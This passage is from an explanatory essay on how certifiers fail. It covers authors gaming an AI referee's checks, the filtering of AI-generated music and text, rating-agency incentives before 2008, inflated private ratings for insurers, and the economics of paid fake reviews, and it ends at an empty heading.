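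### When authors have the same screening tool

Authors can also respond to a screen by running it themselves. Fourie reports that partnerships between Refine, an AI referee that economists built to make technical checks, and two leading economics publishers were announced in August 2026. If authors can use the tool before submitting, they can fix whatever it would flag, whether or not their research is good.

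Fourie's earlier model, in which experts read some papers and a screen judges the rest, shows what this does to a stamp. Let *p* be the chance that experts read a paper, *f* the fee for displaying the stamp and *r* the cost of fixing the flaws the screen would catch. Fixing them helps only if the paper goes to the screen, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If some authors with flagged papers fix them and others don't, the stamp's premium must be

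*f* + *r* / (1 − *p*)

Every author with a flagged paper would pay to fix it if the stamp were worth more than the cost of getting past the screen, and none would if it were worth less. The premium therefore depends on that cost, not on how well the screen tells good papers from bad ones.

For example, suppose that a paper is worth $1,000 to its author if readers know it is good and nothing if they know it is bad. Experts read a quarter of submissions, a fifth of all papers are good, and the stamp is free to display. With the screen from Fourie's earlier example, the premium is $523 if nobody can game it. If altering a flagged paper to pass costs $300, some authors do so until the premium falls to $300 / 0.75, or $400. If it costs only $30, everyone with a flagged paper does so, the screen passes everything it checks, and the premium falls to $250, all of which comes from the bad papers that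 the experts caught.

A screen's accuracy in a trial can therefore be misleading, because authors in the trial had no reason to prepare for the screen. The premium alone doesn't show the damage either, because if good papers are common, it can rise even as the screen stops working.

The result depends on flaws being equally hard to fix in good and bad papers. This is plausible for missing references or badly reported statistics, but less so for a check that requires the author to do the real work. For instance, a computer can check a formal proof, and an author who knows exactly how the checker works still has to supply a valid proof. Fixing flaws can also improve a paper, a benefit Fourie's model leaves out, so such a tool may be worth having even when passing its checks no longer distinguishes one author from another.

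### Filtering that has worked at scale

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, tags albums containing AI-generated tracks and keeps fully AI-generated music out of its recommendations. In November 2025 it reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of uploads, but said they made up only about 0.5% of streams. It considered up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, meaning that bots had played the tracks to collect royalties.

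Deezer can act on a song's origin without judging its quality, and a musician whose song is wrongly flagged loses some exposure but stays on the service. But Deezer's filtering is probably not the only reason AI tracks have a low share of streams. Most new songs by unknown musicians also attract few listeners, and any AI tracks that the detector missed would count as human in both figures.

Reddit and Wikipedia rely much more on people. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts the AI-generated share of both sites at around 5%, compared with up to 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderators part of the credit. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia estimate comes from 2024 research, and people promoting themselves on LinkedIn may have more reason to use AI than people answering a stranger's question.

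Gilbert helps moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Reddit's voting system favours early answers, which gives AI an advantage over a historian who takes hours to write one. The moderators therefore remove every answer that isn't thorough. This rule already kept out jokes and bare links before ChatGPT, and it also keeps out much low-quality AI text without anyone having to prove that AI wrote it.

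Moderators still have to judge whether some users are human, which leaves less time for assessing expertise. Gilbert admits that they have banned real people by mistake, and has seen members leave after false accusations even though the forum allows appeals. Members also accuse one another, often targeting people who are still learning English or who have disabilities. One of the accused was a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years. The moderators who keep Reddit's data largely human are unpaid, while Reddit sells that data to AI companies, including OpenAI.

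## How rating agencies came to approve bad securities

Reddit's moderators work for free, whereas credit-rating agencies earn large fees, mostly from the issuers of the bonds they rate. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and its issuer is the borrower. The highest grade is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB and so on. Most grades have plus and minus versions, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Investors call anything rated below BBB− junk.

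These grades used to be reliable. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010), which presented the findings of a Senate investigation he led, reported that expected losses were below 0.05% on AAA investments and below 1% on BBB ones. But by 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records).

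### Who paid for ratings and who had to use them

Early agencies sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they moved to an issuer-pays model, charging the issuers of the securities they rated. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Once a rating is public, few investors have a reason to pay for it, but the issuer still benefits from a good one.

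Meanwhile, regulators made ratings compulsory for many buyers. Banks had to hold more capital, a cushion against losses, if their investments had lower ratings, and some pension funds could not own junk-rated investments. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began to designate the agencies whose ratings counted. Mergers reduced the original seven to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no others until 2003, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010).

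Buyers who need AAA bonds to satisfy a regulator want the rating even if they don't trust it. An agency could therefore lose much of its credibility and keep much of its income, which weakens the reputational incentive that is supposed to keep curators honest. The law also barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, lists weak SEC oversight first among the causes of the agencies' failure (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010).

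### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank gathers many home loans into a pool and divides the payments into slices called tranches. Suppose homeowners owe the pool $100 million. The top tranche receives the first $80 million they pay, the middle tranche the next $15 million and the bottom tranche the last $5 million. If homeowners fail to pay $10 million, the bottom tranche loses everything and the middle one loses a third of its money, but the top tranche loses nothing. An agency can therefore reasonably give the top tranche a better rating than the loans deserve.

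Lower tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled those too. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) bought tranches rated BBB or A from many mortgage pools and issued new tranches against them. The agencies rated most of the new tranches AAA because they believed the old ones were unlikely to fail together.

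This belief greatly affected the estimated risk of a CDO. Suppose that a CDO holds 100 tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and that its own top tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. If the tranches all fail together or not at all, it is one in 20. An agency could therefore judge the risk of every tranche correctly and still be badly wrong about the CDO. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different regions defaulted at the same time.

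### When an inflated rating pays

An agency might also approve a security that it knows to be weak. In Bolton and colleagues' model, half the securities are good and never default, and the other half are bad and sometimes do. The agency posts its fee and then receives a signal of the security's quality that is usually right. It proposes a good or a bad rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy it. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

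Some investors in the model are trusting and take ratings at face value. The others are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, though they can't see its signal. If a security defaults, investors learn whether the agency reported its signal truthfully. They forgive an honest mistake but ignore a dishonest agency's ratings from then on.

An issuer might have 100 potential investors, 60 trusting ones who take ratings at face value and 40 sophisticated ones who don't. Without a rating, it sells one unit to each investor for $15 and makes $1,500. With a good rating, it can sell two units to each trusting investor at $20 a unit and make $2,400, even though the sophisticated investors see that the rating means nothing and refuse to pay the higher price. The agency can therefore charge up to $900 for a false rating.

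Suppose that the signal is right 90% of the time and that bad securities default 40% of the time. A security with a bad signal then has a 36% chance of defaulting and exposing the agency. If the false rating is worth $900, inflating it pays when the agency's future business is worth less than $2,500, because 36% of $2,500 is $900. With only 45 trusting investors, the false rating would be worth $300 and the threshold would fall to about $830.

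Large customers make the temptation greater. If the issue were three times as big, the agency would need $7,500 of future business to stay honest, and a regular customer can also threaten to take later issues elsewhere. Mortgage securities came from very few customers. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals. They also cite a study that found agencies rated large issuers' products more favourably.

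Booms have a similar effect because defaults are rare. If bad securities defaulted only 10% of the time and nothing else changed, the agency in the example would need $10,000 of future business to stay honest. Investors also check less carefully in a boom, so more of them are trusting. This is consistent with another study cited by Bolton and colleagues, which found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

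In Strausz's model of certification, a high price helps keep a certifier honest by giving it future income to protect. A high fee does the same for a rating agency, but it also rewards the agency for approving the current security. Sophisticated investors therefore distrust an agency whose fee exceeds its expected loss from being caught approving a bad security.

An agency may also build a reputation in order to exploit it. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a single agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then sells inflated ratings. The agency is less likely to stay honest when more of its income comes from complex products.

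The earlier formula for a curator's reputation shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-20 chance that the audience discovers a false verdict, a curator should resist gains of up to 0.45 times its yearly profit. Suppose an agency earns 10 a year from ordinary bonds and 2 from mortgage securities, and lax ratings would double its mortgage profit for one year. The gain of 2 is below the limit of 5.4, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If it instead earns 20 a year from mortgage securities, the limit rises to 13.5 but the gain rises to 20, so it does better by cheating.

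The big three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributes most of the increase to complex products. Individual bankers had even less reason to worry about the future. When a rating analyst questioned the terms of one deal, the banker replied "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

### Why two agencies can be worse than one

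Competition between rating agencies could help investors by letting them compare opinions, but it also allows ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the most favourable.

Suppose there are 100 good securities and 100 bad ones, and every agency is honest and judges 90% of each kind correctly. A single agency gives good ratings to 90 good securities and 10 bad ones, so 90% of the approved securities are good. With two agencies whose mistakes are independent, 99 good securities and 19 bad ones get at least one good rating that the issuer can publish, so only 84% of the approved securities are good.

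A second rating would be very useful if investors could see it. Both agencies would approve 81 good securities and only one bad one. They would disagree about 18 good securities and 18 bad ones, so investors would learn nothing from a split verdict. But issuers with split verdicts hide the bad rating, and trusting investors treat the good one as 90% reliable. Sophisticated investors notice that a rating is missing and correctly infer that it was bad, so shopping for ratings would do no harm if all investors were sophisticated.

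Bolton and colleagues conclude that one honest agency serves the market better than two if enough investors are trusting, though two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings. Competition can also make honesty less likely by reducing the future profits an agency has to protect. Strausz likewise argues that honest certification has some features of a natural monopoly.

Becker and Milbourn, whose study Bolton and colleagues cite, found that corporate bond ratings became less accurate as Fitch gained ground on Moody's and S&P. This is some evidence against the idea that a new competitor automatically raises standards, although accuracy could also have fallen because Fitch grew fastest where companies were becoming harder to rate.

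Evidence from CDOs suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Shopping would explain this, because the missing rating may have been worse. Yet *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Agencies also adjusted their models' results upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. When agencies match each other's leniency, the issuer has no bad rating to hide, so even investors who see every rating can be misled.

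### Too many deals and too much to gain

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave AAA ratings to more than 30 mortgage securities per working day in 2006, and 83% of that year's AAA securities, by value, were later downgraded. One deal could produce several AAA securities. If each produced four or five, as in two deals that Levin describes, 30 securities would come from six to eight deals a day, which is still a lot of complicated analysis.

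*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examined how one of the three big agencies rated 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It compared the share of each CDO rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model supported. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and on average it was 12.1 percentage points larger. For a $1 billion CDO, that is an extra $121 million of AAA securities.

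The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares under the model, the model's AAA share averaged 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustments were close to zero. Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the managers' experience or by extra protections such as insurance, which might have justified departing from the model. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades later. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have rated BBB on average if the agency had made no adjustments and had applied its own standard for default risk.

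Banks that put CDOs together could also design them around the test, because they had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the probable result before they applied. Authors who run a journal's screening tool before submitting have the same advantage. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer whose security fails can restructure it until the top tranche just passes. This restructuring has an economic cost and no real benefit.

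The Senate inquiry found that analysts were short of time and under pressure to approve deals. Levin describes Moody's and S&P as understaffed and overwhelmed, despite record profits. Bankers wanted complex deals closed within days, swapped in worse assets at the last minute and pushed to remove analysts who resisted. An S&P analyst complained in one email about having to "massage" the mortgage figures to protect market share.

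One CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, shows how these pressures could combine. An S&P analyst complained that the bank selling it would not cooperate and said such deals were unlikely to perform. S&P and Moody's still rated its top four tranches AAA in April 2007. Both downgraded the CDO six months later, and it then collapsed.

The rating agencies' overload was partly a business decision. Unlike journal editors, who are often overloaded because they can't find enough volunteers, Moody's could have hired more analysts, since its operating margins were above 50%. But extra analysts would have reduced profits, and more thorough reviews could have sent banks to a competitor. The overload may also have made it easier for lenient ratings to get through, because a rushed analyst has less chance to find a reason to refuse.

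The agencies also avoided correcting old ratings. In July 2006, S&P changed its mortgage model so that BBB subprime securities needed 40% more protection against losses, but it did not retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's also strengthened its model without retesting securities it had already rated. Both agencies began mass downgrades only in July 2007, and S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities on January 30, 2008.

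### The case for the agencies

The agencies were not alone in misjudging the housing market. S&P's president told Congress that almost nobody, including regulators and investors, had expected what happened. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS built CDOs, kept many of the supposedly safest tranches and lost heavily on them, according to *The CDO Machine*. They would hardly have kept those tranches if they had thought the AAA ratings were worthless. Investigators also searched millions of emails for embarrassing ones, so a few quotations are weak evidence of what most analysts believed.

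AAA ratings have a much better record for companies than for CDOs, and this may be because more of the companies seeking AAA are safe, rather than because agencies rate them more honestly. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) interprets AAA as a claim to be 99.99% certain that a bond is safe. If 99% of the companies seeking AAA are safe, because weaker ones don't try, the agency needs evidence that is about 100 times as likely to come from a safe company as from an unsafe one, which is achievable. But if only 30% to 50% of CDOs are safe, the evidence must be 10,000 to 23,000 times as likely to come from a safe CDO as from an unsafe one, and the paper estimates that the best available evidence reaches only 50 to 100 times.

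These inputs are illustrative, but the effect is large under any similar assumptions. With evidence of strength 100, the chance of wrongly passing a security is one in 10,000 for a company but one in 100 for a CDO, if half of CDOs are safe. Even an honest and careful agency would have failed if it had insisted on giving CDOs the same AAA label. It could have used a lower grade or refused to rate them.

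The fall in house prices explains much of the size of the losses, but not why adjustments went up so much more often than down, since honest mistakes should be more evenly balanced. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing CDOs, and the CDOs treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded. In 2006, well before the mass downgrades, S&P employees were also writing to one another about widespread mortgage fraud. The agencies probably believed that house prices would hold up, but they also had good reasons not to look for evidence to the contrary.

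### Private ratings for insurers

A similar problem has appeared among American life insurers, which increasingly buy bonds with private letter ratings. An agency discloses such a rating only to the investor who pays for it. Insurers' holdings of these bonds grew tenfold after regulators proposed stricter rules in 2017, and reached $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of their main investment accounts, according to *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026).

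The new rules, which took effect in 2021, were meant to make insurers safer. They set how much capital an insurer must hold for each bond. Previously, the capital charge was 0.39% of a bond's value for any rating from AAA to A−. Now it is 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−. The new charges match risk more closely, but they also make a slightly better rating more valuable.

Insurers seem to have responded by looking for better ratings. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter. Those with private ratings had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than similar bonds with public ratings. The insurers most affected by the new rules bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Their investments became safer on paper, but adjusting for inflated ratings removed about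 half of the improvement.

Here the investor pays, which is supposed to prevent inflated ratings. Drexler and Polacek note that investor-paid ratings have been stricter than issuer-paid ones in the past. But when the investor is an insurer, it also benefits from a lenient rating, because it has to hold less capital. The regulator and the policyholders need an accurate rating, but neither is the agency's customer. An agency's incentives therefore depend on what its customer wants the rating for.

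How inflated these ratings are remains disputed. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated assets with the same grade, a gap of two to three notches, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. Correcting the ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

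In a rebuttal published by Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), one of the three firms that issue most of these ratings, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) object that the study counted accounting write-downs instead of defaults and treated tiny losses like huge ones. They argue that its strongest results concern junk bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings, and point out that $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. KBRA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the last point is fair. On these estimates, a repeat of 2007 is not imminent, although the study's losses came from fairly calm years.

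Drexler and Polacek answer part of the objection by comparing defaults. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable publicly rated ones, a difference equivalent to one rating notch. Among investment-grade bonds, the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches, so the problem does not seem confined to junk bonds. But they also found that privately rated bonds are harder to sell, which explains a substantial part of their higher yields. Studies that infer rating inflation from yields alone will therefore exaggerate it. This affects Gschossmann and colleagues' finding that privately rated bonds yield nearly a percentage point more than publicly rated ones with the same rating, but not their comparison of capital charges.

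The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators, had found a similar gap. It examined 109 securities that its own staff had rated, and found that the private ratings they later received were three notches higher on average. In 17 cases, the staff had rated the security junk and the private rating was investment grade, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. The typical gap is probably smaller, because an insurer has little reason to seek a second rating unless it expects a better one. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report for further editing, and it had not published a new version by June 2026. Regulators gained the power to challenge individual ratings in January 2026, and *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that they are planning further checks.

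### How far journals and other curators resemble rating agencies

Authors can shop for favorable verdicts, as issuers do. If each journal has a 10% chance of accepting a weak paper and their decisions are independent, an author who tries up to five journals has a 41% chance of getting it accepted, and readers never see the rejections. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole that, for this reason, treats journals and rating agencies as the same kind of certifier. The comparison is imperfect because a paper rejected by leading journals usually ends up in a less prestigious one, whereas a AAA rating from any of the big three agencies satisfied the same regulations.

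Universities that hire and promote by counting publications create demand for them, much as regulators created demand for ratings. An author who needs five publications for promotion may prefer an easy journal to a careful one. The university could insist on careful journals, but it may also gain from the higher count, just as insurers gain from better ratings. When universities and insurers use these approvals to satisfy someone else, they are poor checks on the journals and agencies that issue them.

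Most journals are less exposed than rating agencies to pressure from individual customers. A journal with thousands of authors loses little by rejecting one of them, whereas a rating agency that offended one large bank could lose a noticeable part of its business. Many journals also earn nothing extra from accepting a paper. Journals that charge authors only on acceptance have an incentive more like the agencies', since accepting more papers raises their income even if no single author has any influence.

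Rating agencies differ most from medical journals in how their failures come to light. A bond default has a date and an amount, and anyone can compare it with the rating. Flaws in a medical paper may go unnoticed for decades, and a reader who follows its bad advice may never connect it with the harm. Fear of exposure therefore probably restrains journals less than it restrains rating agencies.

Mortgage securities also failed together, so the agencies could not dismiss their bad ratings as isolated mistakes. Flawed papers usually come to light one at a time, if at all, and a journal can retract each one without anyone learning how many other flawed papers it has approved.

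## How fake reviews are bought, and what review sites do about them

Unlike a rating agency, which employs the analysts who judge a bond, a review site relies on strangers. The site can only judge whether a review probably comes from a real customer, and it has to choose which reviewers to trust on that basis. People usually trust a curator because it would lose future business if it damaged its reputation. That reason applies to the site, but not to a stranger who posts one review under an invented name.

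Businesses have a financial reason to buy good reviews. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School found that an extra star on Yelp, where customers review local businesses, raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%, according to The Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper. A business with few reviews can also raise its average with a small number of fake ones. A restaurant with 10 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars needs five fake five-star reviews to reach 4 stars, whereas one with 200 honest reviews and the same average needs 100.

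### How sellers recruit reviewers

The most detailed account of the trade is *The Market for Fake Reviews* by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021). Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. Anyone could find the groups with a simple search. On an average day in 2020, about 23 groups were active, with some 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they soon reappeared.

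A seller posted a picture of the product and promised a refund. An interested member agreed terms by private message, then searched Amazon for keywords the seller supplied, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon. The member bought the product at full price, which earned the review a "Verified Purchase" label. Sellers usually asked the member to wait ten days and then post a long five-star review with photos. Once the review appeared, the seller refunded the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. For about 15% of products, the seller added a cash payment averaging $6.24. Sellers accepted only reviewers in the United States who had already reviewed other products.

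Amazon has at times let sellers give away products in return for reviews, but those reviewers can write what they like and normally disclose the gift. Here the seller paid only for five-star reviews, and many reviewers never opened the box.

Few of the products were new or badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw them, slightly more than competing products, though earlier fake reviews may have raised that average. Only 94 had been on sale for less than a month. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, and 84% of the products whose sellers the researchers could locate came from China.

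Sellers and business owners continue to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps, according to *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project. They still recruit through Facebook, and specialised websites coordinate the work of people or bots.

### What a fake review costs and earns

Suppose a seller charges $25 for a product that costs $15 to make. Amazon keeps a commission of 8%, so the seller receives $23 when the reviewer buys it. The seller then refunds the $25, plus $1.64 in sales tax and about $0.73 for PayPal's fee. Including the $15 product, the review costs the seller $19.37. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it attracts 2.4 extra customers.

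Products that are cheaper to make need fewer extra customers, as the same calculation shows for other production costs:

| Cost of making a $25 product | Cost of one fake review | Profit on an ordinary sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $9.37 | $18 | 0.5 |
| $15 | $19.37 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $20 | $24.37 | $3 | 8.1 |

If products that are cheaper to make are also worse, the sellers with the worst products have the most to gain from buying fake reviews. He et al., who devised this calculation, note that it leaves out the risk of punishment. It also leaves out how many customers a review attracts, which may be fewer if the product looks shoddy.

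The calculation may also explain why Amazon sellers rarely buy bad reviews for their competitors. A seller would have to pay full price for a rival's product, and the customers this scared away might buy from a third seller.

### How long the benefits last

He and colleagues followed the products on Amazon before, during and after sellers recruited reviewers. In the first two weeks of recruiting, the ratings in new reviews rose by about 0.1 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 and stayed higher for several weeks, although some of the buyers were the paid reviewers. Sales fell after sellers stopped recruiting.

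These changes don't prove that the reviews caused the sales, because many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 provided a better test. Sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting around that time, and because of the purge, those products gained hardly any reviews. The products' sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times improved by about 16%.

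The pandemic made March 2020 an unusual month for shopping, which may have affected some products more than others. But the researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week, and the gap disappeared when they repeated the test as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or four weeks later.

The Amazon data suggest that fake reviews led customers to buy products that disappointed them. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings dropped below their starting level and one-star reviews became more common. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of ratings were one star two months after it stopped. Some customers may have given one star to correct an inflated average, but even they had probably bought something worse than they expected. These results count against the argument, made by some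 economists, that fake reviews can work like advertising. They argue that the maker of a good new product might gain the most from buying a few reviews, because the product has none to show that it is good, and satisfied customers would then add real ones.

### Which hotels and restaurants cheat

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, studied cheating without deciding whether any particular review was fake. In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 American hotels from TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, while Expedia, a booking site, accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through it in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

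A hotel's scores could differ between the sites because different people use them, so the researchers asked whether the difference was larger for hotels with more reason to cheat. Someone who owns one hotel risks only that hotel's reputation, but a company that owns 41 could see a scandal spread to all of them. For example, when an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor posted a warning about the hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

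The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor. Mayzlin and colleagues used Expedia as a benchmark and estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel, which suggests that some owners were also posting fake negative reviews of their neighbours.

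The extra five-star reviews could be genuine, since TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. The extra bad reviews are harder to explain without cheating. Guests would have to like a hotel less because of who owns a nearby one, and this would have to bother TripAdvisor's users more than Expedia's. But the method can't measure the total number of fake reviews, because it misses any cheating that is equally common at all hotels.

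*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examines restaurant reviews on Yelp. Yelp's software moves suspicious reviews to a separate page, and the study uses these filtered reviews as a stand-in for fakes. They made up about 16% of restaurant reviews and tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews.

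This method depends on a filter whose workings Yelp keeps secret. If the filter is more likely to flag praise for little-known restaurants, those restaurants will seem to cheat more even if they don't. Zervas acknowledged to The Crimson that Yelp can hide real reviews and publish fake ones. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, and the results supported their main findings. The hotel study reached similar conclusions about independent businesses and competition without relying on a filter.

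The Amazon sellers' products had good ratings, but sales had been falling in the weeks before the recruiting began. Businesses may turn to fake reviews when they feel they are losing customers, whether or not their ratings are poor.

### What language models change

None of the $19.37 in the earlier example pays for writing. The seller pays for the product, the fees and the commission, and the reviewer supplies the text. A reviewer who can generate it with AI in a few seconds might do more jobs or ask for less cash, but the seller still has to give away the product.

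Writing the review matters more on sites that don't require a purchase. Mayzlin and colleagues mention people who offered on Fiverr, a website for small jobs, to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5. A language model can now produce that text for a fraction of a cent. Whoever posts it still needs an account that the site won't treat as suspicious, and posting a hundred convincing reviews takes many such accounts.

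A recent case in Singapore shows how the two kinds of labour can be combined. The country's competition and consumer regulator alleges that one provider sold fake-review services to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). He allegedly used both AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers on the messaging app Telegram, and he gave clients a dashboard for managing their ratings. He would have had little reason to pay reviewers if his clients needed only text.

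Few estimates exist of how many reviews AI writes, and most come from companies that sell AI detectors. The maker of Pangram, one such detector, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about 3% of the reviews it examined for best-selling products on Amazon. The company benefits when people worry about AI text, though 3% is not an alarming figure. The estimate measures how many reviews were written by AI, not how many were fake.

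Trustpilot, a site for reviewing companies, says that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews and that more than one in ten of the reviews it received in 2025 were fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). These figures include only the fakes that Trustpilot caught, whether written by people or AI. Large numbers could mean that the filter works well or that the problem is serious, and Trustpilot has an interest in the first interpretation.

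Shoppers probably can't tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model just by reading them. In an experiment by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), people who tried were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The language models tested did no better. Newer models are much better at recognising AI text, but reviews are often short, which makes detection harder.

Sites can use evidence that shoppers never see, such as an account's history. The reviews Amazon deleted from the products in the Facebook study were longer and had more photos than the ones it kept, so Amazon was evidently not just looking for lazy writing. During the March 2020 purge, the deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. Better writing would not have hidden those reviewers' past behaviour. AI is therefore a greater threat to filters that rely on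 wording than to those that rely on who posts what and when.

### Why a site might leave fakes up

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews of the products that He and colleagues followed. The deletions seemed well targeted, but deleted reviews had been up for more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so many sellers could recruit reviewers, benefit from the extra sales and stop long before the reviews disappeared.

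Amazon says it employed more than 8,000 people and spent more than $500 million to fight fraud and abuse in 2019. Its delays may have come from overload, since carefully checking a realistic review takes time. But overload doesn't explain why the products kept their improved search positions for months, even after Amazon had identified many of the fakes. The researchers also saw little sign of Amazon banning sellers or removing products. They suggest that demoting these products in search results could make fake reviews highly unprofitable.

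Amazon earns a commission on the extra sales, including sales to the paid reviewers. The average product in the study cost about $33, so four extra sales a week would bring Amazon $11 to $20 at commissions of 8% to 15%. Its real gain is probably smaller, because many shoppers would otherwise have bought a competing product on Amazon. But it also risks teaching shoppers to distrust all its ratings. He and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon was weighing the gain against this risk or was just bad at stopping the trade.

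Stricter rules can also leave a site with fewer reviews. The average hotel in the comparison of travel sites had 42 reviews on Expedia, which required a booking, and 120 on TripAdvisor. Proof of purchase doesn't guarantee honesty either. Of the reviews that Amazon deleted, 98% came from verified purchases, a slightly higher share than among those it kept. A site can keep more reviews by labelling suspicious ones instead of deleting them. In laboratory experiments cited by He and colleagues, this policy could increase people's trust in a site.

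Sites that sell advertising or other services to the businesses they list have a further reason to be cautious about removing reviews, because a business may stop paying if it loses favourable ones. Credit rating agencies depend on issuers in a similar way, but a restaurant doesn't have to pay Yelp to be rated.

Many business owners have accused Yelp of hiding good reviews when they refused to advertise. Yelp denies this and says its automatic filter hid the reviews. In 2014 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by several businesses. The court held that businesses had no right to favourable reviews on Yelp, so even if Yelp had used reviews to sell advertising, that would at most have been hard bargaining, not extortion. The ruling therefore did not establish that the filter was neutral. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, closed its own investigation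 of Yelp without taking action.

Luca and Zervas tested the accusation more directly and found no evidence that Yelp's filter treated advertisers' reviews differently. This is good evidence against systematic favouritism in the filter, at least for the restaurants and years they studied. It can't rule out misleading promises by individual salespeople. Yelp also contacts many businesses about advertising while its filter is always removing reviews, so some owners will lose good reviews shortly after declining to advertise and may suspect a connection even if there is none.

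In 2012 the British advertising regulator ordered TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were "honest, real, or trusted", because the company could not assure readers that all of them were genuine.

### Fines for buying reviews

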